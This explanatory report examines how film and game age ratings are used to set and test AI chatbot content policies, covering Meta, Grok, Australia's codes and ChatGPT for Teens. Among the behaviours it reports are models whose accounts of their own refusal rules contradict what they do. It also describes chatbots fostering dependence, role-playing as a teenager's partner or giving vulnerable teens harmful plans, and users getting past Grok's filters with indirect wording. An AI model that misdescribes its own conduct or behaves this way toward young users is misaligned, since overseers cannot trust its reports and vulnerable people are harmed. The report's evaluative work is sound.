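For each category, Mittal asked each model when it would refuse, when it would comply, and whether a fictional or professional framing would change its answer. Another step sorted the stated rules into absolute refusals, refusals with exceptions, and rules that also depended on framing. Mittal then sent the models test requests in fresh conversations, without showing them their earlier answers, and collected 47,496 observations.

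| Model | Consistency with its stated rules | Categories with no usable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29% | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25% | 0 |

All four models gave the same type of rule in only five of the 45 categories (11%). In 82% of the contradictions, a model's stated rule was to always refuse, but it complied. DeepSeek's stated rule, for example, was to refuse all requests for religious proselytising, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism.

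The consistency scores partly measure how often models refuse. All 14,072 contradictions came from clearly harmful requests, for which all three types of rule predicted a refusal. A model that refused every one of those requests would have looked perfectly consistent on them. The audit would therefore not show whether a model refuses stories that it claims to allow.

The wording of the questions may also have encouraged rigid answers. Mittal demanded precise criteria and told the models their behaviour would be tested, and acknowledges that this could have inflated the contradictions. Another limitation is that DeepSeek-V3.1 classified the stated rules, including its own, although GPT-4o agreed with 87% of its classifications.

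Still, the Hinduism example shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat a model's description of its rules as the developer's policy. A novelist who asks whether a model will write a torture scene may get a confident "no" even if the model would write it, so requesting the scene is a better test.

### A deliberate difference from film

A developer may intend its policy to differ from a film rating because a chatbot is a different medium. To check whether the difference was intended, the evaluator should look for a written reason that predates the test, then see whether the policy and the rating differ only where that reason applies.

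OpenAI has a rule against first-person violent roleplay with teenagers. To test whether this rule could explain a model's refusals, an evaluator can ask for the same PG-level sword fight twice, once as a story about two knights and once as a roleplay in which the teenager is one of them. If the model writes the story and declines the roleplay, the result is consistent with a deliberate choice by OpenAI. If it refuses both, the roleplay rule can't explain why it refused the story.

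A developer can also choose to be looser than a rating board, for instance because a reader doesn't see or hear a wound described in prose. That reason would justify a more graphic written scene but not a more graphic picture, so the evaluator should test both. A reason the developer gives only after someone publishes the mismatch deserves more suspicion, because a developer can usually think of some difference between a chatbot and a cinema.

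### When the rating may be wrong

Rated works are most useful for finding a badly placed threshold or a missing context rule, because rating boards have already judged similar acts at different strengths and in different settings. They help less with the other causes of a mismatch, because people can test for ambiguous wording without ratings and need the developer's own documents to identify a departure or a deliberate choice.

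A match with the ratings doesn't show that the policy is sound either. If a rule is stricter than the BBFC's standard for a 15, but the model is more lenient than the rule, the model's output could still match what the BBFC would allow. Training the model to follow the rule better would then make it too restrictive.

A mismatch shows that the developer either chose to differ from the rating or overlooked a decision it should have made. The rating itself may be wrong. For example, a test that used *Goldfinger*'s outdated PG rating could count a justified refusal as over-restriction.

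## Companies and regulators that tied AI output to ratings

Few of the developers whose models researchers have tested promised to follow an age rating. Since October 2025, though, two companies and one country have tied AI output to ratings. Meta told parents that its AI would keep to the standard of a PG-13 film when talking to teenagers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, announced that Grok's image generator could show whatever an R-rated film could. Australia used its adult film and game categories to define what online services, including AI chatbots, must keep from children.

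| | Meta | Grok Imagine | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed standard | American PG-13, later "movie ratings for ages 13+" | American R | R 18+ and X 18+ |
| Users affected | Teenagers | Users who switch on adult content | Under-18s |
| Who set the rule | Meta, without the film association | Musk, in posts on X | Industry bodies, with the regulator's approval |
| Who enforces it | Meta | xAI | The regulator, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million |
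| What followed | Meta changed its wording but kept its policies | Journalists found explicit videos | Risky chatbots have to check ages |

Meta faced legal pressure over the name of the rating, and xAI over its assurances about images of real people. Australia is the only place where it matters legally whether a particular scene falls within the borrowed rating category.

### Meta's promise to parents

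On 14 October 2025, Meta announced that it would automatically put Instagram users under 18 into a "13+" setting, which they could leave only with a parent's permission. It would also use age-prediction software to find teenagers who claimed to be adults. The company said it wanted to "speak the language of parents" (Najib, 2025, *Instagram announces new PG-13 content standards for teen users*).

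Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) gives little detail about AI beyond Meta's promise that responses would not feel out of place in a PG-13 film. It gives more detail about Instagram itself, where Meta would hide or stop recommending posts with strong language, certain risky stunts or marijuana paraphernalia. Meta would also block teenagers' searches for words such as "alcohol" and "gore".

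Some of these limits are stricter than PG-13. The American film board allows some drug use and usually one "fuck" at that rating, and PG-13 action films often show dangerous stunts. Meta may have good reason to be stricter, since a teenager is probably more likely to copy a stunt a stranger filmed on a phone than one from a superhero film. But a parent who took the PG-13 comparison literally would misunderstand the setting.

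Meta also used the comparison to explain what its filters might miss, warning that teenagers might occasionally come across suggestive content or strong language, as they might in a film for their age. But raters have heard the swear word in a PG-13 film and decided that most parents would accept it, while the same word may appear on Instagram only because the software failed to catch it.

Meta also had evidence from parents about where to set its limits. It invited thousands of them around the world to judge whether real Instagram content was suitable for teenagers, and collected more than three million ratings. This was more useful than asking which answers people preferred, as OpenAI did in its 2025 study. But even 10,000 parents would have had to rate 300 posts each to produce that many ratings. In the Annenberg experiment, parents became much more lenient after only six clips, so the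 parents Meta invited may have too, unless they spread the work over many sessions.

In September 2025 Meta asked American and British parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2% of the posts struck most parents as inappropriate. By that measure, a post that 45% of parents objected to would count as acceptable, and a teenager who scrolled through 200 recommendations could still see three that most parents would reject. The review covered Instagram posts, so it is not evidence that the responses of Meta's AI would suit teenagers.

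Meta also commissioned a survey in which 95% of American parents of teenagers said the new settings would be helpful. This shows parents liked the idea, but they could hardly know yet whether the settings worked.

### The film association's objection

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which helps run the American film rating system, owns the registered trademark PG-13. On the day of Meta's announcement, MPA chairman Charles Rivkin welcomed efforts to protect children but called any claimed connection with the film ratings "inaccurate", according to Daily Excelsior's *Instagram says it's safeguarding teens by limiting them to PG-13 content*. The association said Meta had not contacted it beforehand.

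Ortutay (2025) reported in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* that the association sent Meta the letter on 28 October, telling it to "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings. The association called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading". It argued that parents watch an entire film before rating it, while Meta seemed to rely heavily on AI and other automated tools. It also feared that the comparison could erode trust in film ratings.

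Meta replied that it had never meant to suggest that the association was its partner or had rated anything on Instagram. It said it had brought its policies closer to a familiar standard so that parents could better understand what their teenagers would see.

Josh Golin, who runs the child-safety non-profit Fairplay, complained to Fortune (2025) that Meta wanted to reassure parents and forestall legislation. He may be right about the motive, but a company can adopt a sensible limit for self-interested reasons.

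On 19 December, Meta replaced "guided by PG-13" with "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" and added a note that the association was not rating content on Instagram. The change came after Rivkin repeated the association's case in The Washington Post.

Meta and the Motion Picture Association announced an agreement on 31 March 2026. According to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed that from 15 April it would "substantially reduce" its references to PG-13 and publish a fuller disclaimer. In the disclaimer, Meta says that the association neither rates content on Instagram nor endorses its settings. Meta also concedes that it does not moderate posts the way a ratings board judges films, and that teenagers may therefore see things a film rating would not lead parents to expect.

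The association got less than it had demanded. Meta may still mention PG-13 sometimes, and it said its review of its teen policies and the resulting updates would stand. The dispute ended in an agreement, so no court decided whether the phrase "guided by PG-13" was unlawful, and other developers have no ruling to rely on.

### The trademark and the rating process

The association made a trademark complaint and an argument about how ratings are decided, and the two have different consequences for AI developers.

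The trademark complaint concerns who may use the name and whether parents will assume that the association is involved. If the association had licensed the name to Meta, the complaint would have disappeared without any change to Instagram's filters. A developer that used the published criteria internally and never advertised doing so would presumably not face this complaint.

The association's argument about process would still apply if Meta had a licence. The association said that Meta's restrictions "literally cannot be 'guided by'" the rating because Meta does not follow the board's process. Taken literally, this goes too far, because Meta could read the criteria and write rules that reflected them. Similarly, a screenwriter who cuts a second "fuck" from a script to get a PG-13 is guided by the rating before a rater sees the film, and the board's chair may advise on scripts.

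The argument is more convincing as a warning about what parents infer from the label. When a film is rated PG-13, parents can assume that a group of other parents watched the whole film and agreed on the rating, and that a filmmaker who disagreed could have appealed. But nobody reads an AI's response before a teenager does. Meta was testing a tool that let parents flag unsuitable material, but it covered Instagram posts, not AI responses.

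A developer can use the board's criteria without its process, but it can't expect the results to deserve the same trust. Meta kept whatever criteria it had borrowed but mostly stopped using the name, which had made the policy easy for parents to understand.

The new wording also made the AI rule harder to test. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, a post by Instagram's head and Meta's chief AI officer (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that Meta revised after the agreement, states the goal that AI should not give teenagers "age-inappropriate responses that would feel out of place in an age-appropriate movie". An evaluator could have compared the AI's responses with the PG-13 criteria, but the new wording is circular and leaves the evaluator to choose a standard for "age-appropriate".

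Meta's main announcement still refers to a film "rated for ages 13+", which is more precise but doesn't identify the country. Britain has no 13 rating, and its nearest film categories are 12A and 15. The disclaimer does name the American association's guidelines as the inspiration.

This matters more now that the setting has spread beyond the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where it began. Meta announced the expansion in *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026). Scandinavian film ratings give more weight to violence and less to sex than American ones do. If Meta uses the same criteria everywhere, Swedish parents may get a setting based on American priorities, with a label that doesn't mention any country.

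### Limits that PG-13 could not supply

Meta added rules for AI that have no equivalent in film ratings. Its AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, should not discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers in age-inappropriate ways, and should direct them to expert help where appropriate. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters that focused on subjects such as education, sport and hobbies and did not engage in romance.

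A PG-13 film can contain plenty of romance, and American raters may allow a brief mention of suicide even at PG. With a chatbot, the part a teenager plays in the conversation is more of a worry than what they read. OpenAI's rule against first-person violent roleplay with teenagers is based on a similar concern.

Meta also promised controls that have no equivalent in a film rating. Parents would be able to block specific characters, turn off one-to-one chats with characters or see what subjects their teenagers had discussed with AI. From 2026, a stricter setting called Limited Content would further restrict AI conversations. By offering this setting to parents who find films for ages 13 and over too mature, Meta acknowledged that one level borrowed from film ratings would not suit every family.

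In January 2026 Meta said it would temporarily stop teenagers worldwide from using its AI characters while it built a new version with the promised controls. Teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant. Meta gave the new version as its reason and didn't say that the film standard had failed, so the pause is poor evidence against PG-13 as a guide. But the standard governed teenagers' conversations with AI characters for only a few months before the pause.

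### Musk's appeal to R-rated films

xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025, with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content. That date comes from the City of Baltimore's *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), a consumer-protection complaint against Musk's companies. The comparison with films came five months later, when xAI was facing a worldwide backlash over sexualised images of real people.

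On 14 January 2026 Musk wrote that, with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", consistent with R-rated films on Apple TV. He called this the "de facto standard in America" and said the limit would vary elsewhere with local law. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) quotes part of the post, and Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reproduces most of it.

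Musk stated a much broader rule on 12 March: "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine." The entertainment site Netflix Junkie called this an official alignment of Grok's content guidelines in *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards* (2026), but its only evidence of a change was Musk's post.

The two statements would lead to different policies. The January statement covers only upper-body nudity, excludes real people and allows for regional differences. The March statement has none of these limits and also covers violence, drugs and language. Because R-rated films can show far more than upper-body nudity, the January statement would require a much stricter filter on requests for naked bodies.

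Read literally, the March rule also has no upper limit. It allows Grok Imagine to generate whatever an R-rated film can show, but it doesn't prohibit anything stronger. Musk probably meant R to be the upper limit too, but a written policy would have to state that.

Even as a ceiling, R is a strange choice for an image generator because it gives adults less than the film system does. Films too strong for an R are rated NC-17, and adults can still watch them. Children, however, may get more access through Grok than the film system allows. Cinemas that follow the ratings require under-17s to bring an adult to an R-rated film, while Grok users have to switch on adult content. Baltimore alleges that Grok lacked meaningful age verification. If so, xAI adopted the R rating's content standard without its age check.

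Apple is also an awkward example for Musk's argument. He cited it for the American standard, but Apple does not apply that standard to interactive software. Apple TV carries R-rated films, while the App Store bans prolonged graphic or sadistic violence, which an R-rated horror film may contain.

### Grok's written rules and its output

xAI's written policies did not match the March post. According to IBTimes UK, its terms of service say that Grok may generate "sexual situations", which is too vague to correspond to R or any other rating. The documentation also bans using Grok for harm or abuse. Baltimore's complaint adds that, as xAI presents them, Grok's use policies forbid sexualised depictions of real people and minors. A satirical R-rated film could show a politician in a sex scene, so on a literal reading the March post allowed something that the written policies prohibited.

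Public posts are a poor way to set a content policy, partly because readers can't tell which statement takes priority. If Grok refuses the satirical scene, a user could say it broke Musk's rule, and xAI could reply that Grok followed the written one.

Grok's output went beyond an R rating in at least some cases. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reported that WIRED journalists had examined hundreds of public links to material on Grok's website and found fully explicit videos of apparently synthetic women undressing or taking part in sexual acts. Users often got past the filters by indirectly describing what they wanted.

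WIRED's search shows that the filters failed, but not how often, because the links were not a random sample and Grok keeps users' creations private by default. Researchers told WIRED that filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced the amount of Grok content that undressed real people. That reduction is not evidence that images of imaginary people stayed within an R rating.

Grok's behaviour had also failed to match xAI's announcements earlier. In January xAI said it had limited image creation and editing to paying subscribers. The next morning the Associated Press could still use the editing tool on a free account, according to Kurtenbach's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026). xAI had also promised to block content wherever local law prohibited it. Outside the United States, then, Grok's limits would depend on local law, and the R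 rating would matter only where the law allowed R-rated content.

Baltimore then sued in March 2026, and in November Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general had sued several of Musk's companies. According to Popular AI, Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards against sexual images of people who had not consented. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately bypassed the protections. The courts have yet to decide either state's case.

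These lawsuits are a warning to any company that announces a rule like the R-rated one, although they are not about that rule. If a developer tells the public that its model stays within a rating, consumers may rely on that assurance, and a court may compare it with what the model produced. In May 2026 SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok. It also acknowledged that the more permissive modes carried a higher risk of explicit content.

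### How Australia's codes define restricted material

Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes began with the Online Safety Act, which came into force in January 2022. Under the Act, industry bodies draft codes and the online safety regulator, eSafety, decides whether to register them. If a draft is inadequate, eSafety can write its own standard for that part of the industry.

That power gave eSafety some leverage over the drafting. eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* explains that five industry bodies received formal notices to begin work in July 2024 and consulted the public that autumn. In April 2025 the commissioner told them that, in her preliminary view, their drafts would not adequately protect the community. They submitted revised drafts in May, but in June she asked for further changes to some. By then, one of eSafety's main concerns was companion chatbots, which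 simulate a friend or partner. The draft measures did not cover companion features inside social media, messaging and similar services.

eSafety registered three of the codes in June 2025 and the other six in September. All nine were in effect by 9 March 2026, although some age checks for search engines and app stores were not due until June and September.

The law defines the restricted material using the National Classification Scheme, which Australia uses to rate films and games. Class 1 is broadly material that the scheme has refused to classify or would refuse. Class 2 is material that has received or would receive an adult classification, which for films means R 18+ or X 18+. The codes cover class 2 and class 1C, the part of class 1 that consists of pornography involving certain fetishes. eSafety lists the subjects as online pornography, high-impact violence, simulated gambling, and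 material relating to self-harm, suicide and disordered eating.

The words "would receive" mean that an AI developer has to predict how the scheme would treat a scene the Classification Board has never seen, because the chatbot hasn't written it yet. A government department has described the scheme's film and game guidelines as ambiguous, which makes it particularly hard to predict how borderline violence would be rated. The Australian developer therefore faces much the same problem as Meta does with PG-13, except that a regulator can disagree with the developer's prediction.

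The codes use only the adult end of the Australian rating scale. A 13-year-old needs to bring an adult to see an MA 15+ film, but strong violence at that level is not class 2 material. The codes would therefore allow a chatbot to write a violent scene of that strength for a 13-year-old without checking the user's age. A developer that complies still has to decide for itself what suits younger teenagers.

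The scheme also fits prose poorly. A bookshop can sell an ordinary Australian novel without a classification, even one with a prolonged torture scene. The codes focus on images and video but also cover AI-generated material. Depending on how eSafety applies them to text, a chatbot might have to check a user's age before writing a scene that a teenager could buy in a paperback.

### Who has to check ages

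The codes require services to protect children from restricted material and to give all Australians information and tools to limit their own exposure. The duties are heaviest where the risk is highest. According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, these services have to check ages:

- pornography sites
- social media services that allow pornography or self-harm material
- AI chatbots and other generative services that can produce restricted material "without appropriate safeguards"
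- online games rated R 18+
- some app stores, when a user wants an app rated 18+
- search engines, before they remove the blur from restricted results

The condition on AI services seems to let developers choose between keeping children out and making a chatbot that reliably avoids writing R 18+ scenes, in which case they may not need to check anyone's age.

eSafety says explicitly that the codes do not stop adults from getting legal material that is restricted by age. Suppose an Australian novelist wants a prolonged, bloody murder that would earn a film an R 18+. The codes allow a chatbot to write it once the developer has established that the novelist is an adult. In this respect the law treats the rating much as a cinema does, as a reason to check the customer and not as a reason to cut the scene. Material that adults may not have either is mostly the subject of separate codes and standards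 on unlawful content.

The novelist may still get a refusal, because the Australian codes allow companies to write R 18+ scenes for adults but don't require them to. A developer that finds age checks expensive or unreliable can comply by blocking those scenes for everyone. OpenAI's trouble with age checks before it shelved its adult mode shows why a developer might be tempted to do this.

Services can choose any appropriate method of age assurance. The codes don't require government identification, and services don't have to share users' information with the government or anyone else. This flexibility protects privacy, but it also means two chatbots with the same content policy could let through very different numbers of children.

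A company that fails to follow a code is not automatically fined, but it may face a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it breaches a direction to comply. eSafety looks for systemic failures, not individual cases in which a child sees something unsuitable, and children face no penalty. Chatbots that can generate sexually explicit or otherwise harmful material were among eSafety's first priorities for 2026.

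One reason for the codes, accidental exposure to pornography, applies less to chatbots than to other services. eSafety's research found that a third of young people who had seen online pornography first came across it unintentionally before they were 13. Blurring search results addresses that problem. A teenager who asks a chatbot for an explicit story is seeking it deliberately, although a companion chatbot might turn a conversation sexual without being asked. For deliberate requests, protection depends on whether the age check or the safeguard works, because a teenager has a reason to get around both.

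### Ratings for the chatbot as a product

App stores give each chatbot app a single age rating, however much its responses vary. In Apple's App Store, for example, including a romantic virtual companion makes the whole app 18+.

In Australia, such a label can now have legal consequences, because some app stores must check a user's age before an 18+ download. The check makes the label more like a cinema rating, but it also gives developers a stronger motive to understate what their chatbots do if the store relies on their answers. A developer that declares a romantic companion loses any customer who won't prove their age, while a rival that describes the same feature as friendly conversation may keep them.

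An app's rating also covers only one way of reaching a model. People can use Grok on X, on its website or in its own app, and Baltimore alleges that the app can produce more explicit images than the chatbot on X. A parent who blocks the app because of its rating still leaves X and the website accessible. eSafety raised a similar gap in 2025, when the industry's draft left out companion features inside social media and messaging services.

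## Risks that age ratings do not measure

A film plays the same way for everyone and can't respond to a viewer in distress, so a rating board needs to judge only what the film contains. A chatbot's replies can do harm even when no board would rate them above PG, because the harm may depend on who is reading or on what the replies leave out.

### Replies to a teenager in crisis

Suppose a 17-year-old athlete who has been treated for an eating disorder asks a chatbot to help her follow a strict diet before a competition. A few messages later, she mentions feeling faint after practice. The diet advice would contain no sex, violence or swearing and might be ordinary for a healthy adult, but it could be dangerous for her. A chatbot can detect the danger only by connecting what she has said in different messages.

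Testers posed as this athlete for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology. It had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, so it repeated the same prompts after the teen version launched on 18 August. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts across both rounds.

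The prompts included 390 different ones about mental health. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a crisis resource, which could be a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical service.

ChatGPT was more reliable at withholding harmful content than at directing teenagers to help. It refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for self-harm or disordered eating. Clinicians judged much of its advice sound, and in some areas better than before the launch.

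| Replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the new teen mode launched, about 52 of the 201 replies gave no crisis resource. The share that gave one fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six replies that could be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more, but a reply without a hotline could still be adequate if it sent the teenager to a doctor. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds, so the teen mode did not necessarily cause either fall.

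ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to these prompts contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. One prompt described a friend who had sent a goodbye message and stopped answering. An adult would probably want to know first where the friend was.

### Parental alerts and OpenAI's objections

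OpenAI promises to alert a parent with a linked account in some high-risk situations. To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and had testers play teenagers in crisis for up to an hour. Every conversation included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

Alerts worked slightly better on older accounts. After the launch, one account with weeks of test conversations produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Before the launch, one alert had taken three hours and another three days. But the testers had sent 251 crisis prompts from the newer account, and neither alert included the time of the conversation that triggered it.

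OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still sent no alerts.

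This objection weakens the result, because the accounts that had been linked for longer were only part of a group of little more than a dozen. It also weakens the institute's theory that alerts depend on an account's history instead of the severity of a disclosure. Most new accounts had neither a history nor, if OpenAI is right, a working link, so the test can't easily separate the two explanations. But OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page only after reviewing the draft assessment, so until then parents could easily have assumed that alerts worked immediately.

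OpenAI also disputed the test of its age-prediction software. Testers had used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, said they were 13 and talked about middle school, but ChatGPT never moved them into the teen version. OpenAI said that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that users get some added protection while they wait (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The institute's test shows that a 13-year-old who lies about their age can spend at least a week without the full safeguards, but it lasted only seven days, too short to show whether the software would eventually have worked.

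OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period. The two findings could both be true, because OpenAI described an increase in how often hotline resources appeared, while the institute measured how often they appeared when psychiatrists thought some resource was needed. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, although none of those prompts called for them. Unnecessary referrals would raise OpenAI's figure without helping anyone in danger.

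Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses. This would normally give it a reason to be lenient, but it is also a campaigning group, and harsh verdicts bring it attention.

### Passing on content and failing on conduct

A film ratings board would find little to restrict in ChatGPT's replies, because most were calm, contained no graphic detail and told the teenager to speak to an adult. The psychiatrists instead judged whether each reply did what the situation required. A missing hotline number does not raise a film's rating, and a parental alert isn't part of the dialogue that a board would rate.

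A strict content limit could even make the replies worse. Lines like "Have you taken anything?" and "Call an ambulance now" make a scene more intense, and direct questions about suicide could raise its age rating. A model trained to use the mildest possible language might therefore avoid the questions a clinician would ask. The institute did not test this explanation, but it is a reason to exempt crisis replies from any limit based on age ratings.

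Common Sense Media (2025), working with a mental-health laboratory at Stanford, found a similar split in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at handling explicit material about suicide and self-harm but still consistently failed to recognise other signs of mental illness.

### Romantic role-play

A romantic role-play with a chatbot can be worded as innocently as a film romance. But the user is one of the couple, with the software playing the other, rather than someone watching two other people fall in love.

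ChatGPT for Teens blocked obvious requests, such as "I want to kiss you". But when testers asked "Are you cheating on me?" or offered to buy it new clothes, it answered as their partner. A film board would allow a jealous question even in a U-rated film. The risk here is that a 13-year-old is asking the question and the chatbot answers as their partner.

In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's executive director said the role-play safeguards were among those that worked. The institute's written assessment is less favourable about violence. In one scene, a father and daughter were at a carnival when a shooting began. ChatGPT promised to keep it non-graphic, then narrated the father's escape in the first person. A 12A film could probably show as much, but the scene broke OpenAI's under-18 rule on violent role-play. The institute gives examples of these lapses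 but no failure rate, so they might be rare.

### Emotional dependence

When testers told ChatGPT that their friends thought they talked to it too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It also agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned that sleep is important. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when another person posed a risk, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

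One friendly sentence from a chatbot is harmless to most teenagers, but hundreds of them over several months may encourage dependence, especially in someone who has few friends. Rating boards do consider repetition, but they mean repeated violence or swearing within a work, whereas conversations with a companion chatbot have no fixed end. The institute's test found that ChatGPT used language that could encourage dependence, but adults played the teenagers, so it did not show that anyone became dependent.

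Companion chatbots are a more direct example of a risk that age ratings do not measure. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes their characters as highly affirming and likely to foster one-sided relationships that resemble real ones.

In October 2025, the Australian regulator eSafety required four AI companion services to explain how they had protected children over the previous three months. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, published in March 2026, concluded that none had robust age assurance. The services relied on app store ratings or on users stating their own age.

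| Service | Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in prompts | Dedicated safety staff or moderators | Change after eSafety's notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Yes | Yes | Added age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chai | No | Yes | Restricted free chat |
| Chub AI | No | None | Withdrew from Australia |
| Nomi | No | None | Promised further age checks |

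Some findings concern content that ratings do cover. Chub AI and Nomi, for example, did not check prompts and replies across all their models for material such as pornography. A better content filter would help with that, but it would not direct suicidal users to a crisis service or give Nomi a safety team. The findings come mainly from the companies' own answers. Companies have little reason to invent failings, so their admissions of gaps are more reliable than their claims about safeguards.

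User reports are a poor guide to how common the problem is. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide and Nomi confirmed two. The services differ in size, and users attached to a companion may be the least likely to report it.

eSafety also surveyed 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17. Only 8% had ever used a companion app, but 79% had used either a companion or a general AI assistant. Of those users, 54% had done so for "companion-type purposes", such as talking about their feelings or asking what to do in a situation. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed. The definition is broad and includes advice about physical health, but the figures suggest that a rule covering only apps sold as companions would miss most of these conversations.

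Australia's codes use ratings to define restricted material, but according to eSafety, they also require companion chatbots to provide appropriate crisis and mental-health information. A developer could therefore block every scene that would be rated R 18+ and still break the codes by not providing this information.

### Usable instructions

Some rating boards already restrict detailed instructions and acts that children could copy. But a film gives every viewer the same information, whereas an AI model can answer a user's follow-up questions.

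A chatbot can tailor its advice to one person. ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically warned them about the risks, then gave them detailed, personalised plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. A 2026 assessment by another group found far less of this, but it used different tests.

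The later tests show why the wording of a single answer is a poor guide to its risk. One persona, a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm, asked a dangerous question, and ChatGPT redirected her. She then presented it as a school project and later as a question about cooking. A cookery programme rated U could answer the cooking question, which was dangerous only because of her earlier messages.

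A scene's severity is also a poor guide to whether someone could use it to cause harm. A gory murder scene may teach a reader nothing, while a bland list of quantities and temperatures could help someone make a weapon. Lowering the permitted rating from 18 to 12A would remove the murder scene but might still allow the list.

### Images of real people

In late December 2025, Grok began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted on X. Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that users could ask it to put a woman in a transparent bikini. The edited images were publicly visible, so other users could spread them.

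The non-profit AI Forensics analysed 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. About 400 of them (2%) showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Thirty of those showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Officials in Europe, India, Malaysia and Brazil condemned the images or began inquiries.

Sexualised images of children are unacceptable whatever their source, and rating systems exclude them. Images of adults raise a different problem, because ratings do not consider whether the person shown consented. Many films rated PG or 12A show a woman in a bikini, and a board would give the same rating to a picture of an invented woman in a bikini as to a photograph of a real woman altered to show her in one. The real woman may have posted a picture of herself in a winter coat and never agreed to the change.

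Film boards rarely have to consider whether a performer agreed to appear nude, because the production has normally settled that first. An actor reads the script, signs a contract and can refuse a nude scene. The raters can then focus on how the nudity will affect an audience. An image generator has no such step, so it can produce a nude image of a real person without anyone asking for that person's consent.

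When Musk appealed to R-rated films, he borrowed a standard meant for viewers and left out the agreement that usually protects performers. His January version of the rule did exclude real people, but film ratings do not contain that exclusion, so it had to be enforced separately. A developer still has to know whether the picture shows a real person and whether that person agreed, however mild the permitted nudity is.

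### What game ratings already include

Supporters of ratings can reasonably reply to much of this that games are interactive too, and that game rating boards have already begun to consider more than what appears on the screen.

In North America, the ESRB attaches notices to games that let players interact, share their location, buy things or reach the open internet. It began putting the notices for interaction and purchases on boxed games in 2018, and the ESRB's *Introducing a New Interactive Element* (2020) added one for purchases with random contents, often called loot boxes. These notices inform parents but don't affect the age rating.

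In a briefing on its new criteria, Europe's game rating system, PEGI (2026), distinguished a game's content from parents' newer concerns, such as how long a child plays, with whom and at what cost. Since June 2026, game features related to these concerns have affected the age label itself.

| Feature | Lowest usual PEGI label | ESRB notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests | 7 | None |
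| Penalties for staying away | 12 | None |
| Time-limited or quantity-limited offers | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default | In-game purchases |
| Paid random items | 16 | In-game purchases, including random items |
| Chat with no way to block or report people | 18 | Users interact |

Games that turn spending off by default get a lower age label, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. This gives publishers a reason to change their designs. A similar rule could give a lower label to chatbots that turn romantic characters off until a parent allows them.

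The change has already raised the ratings of several games. Raisbeck (2026) reported in *FC 27 age rating explained* that the EA Sports football series had always been rated 3+, but that its latest game is rated 16 because players can buy random items. PEGI began re-rating existing games in October, and VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) reported that the ratings of *Pokémon Go* and *Mario Kart Tour* had also gone up. By contrast, the ESRB rates *EA Sports College Football 26* E for Everyone, although that game also sells random items.

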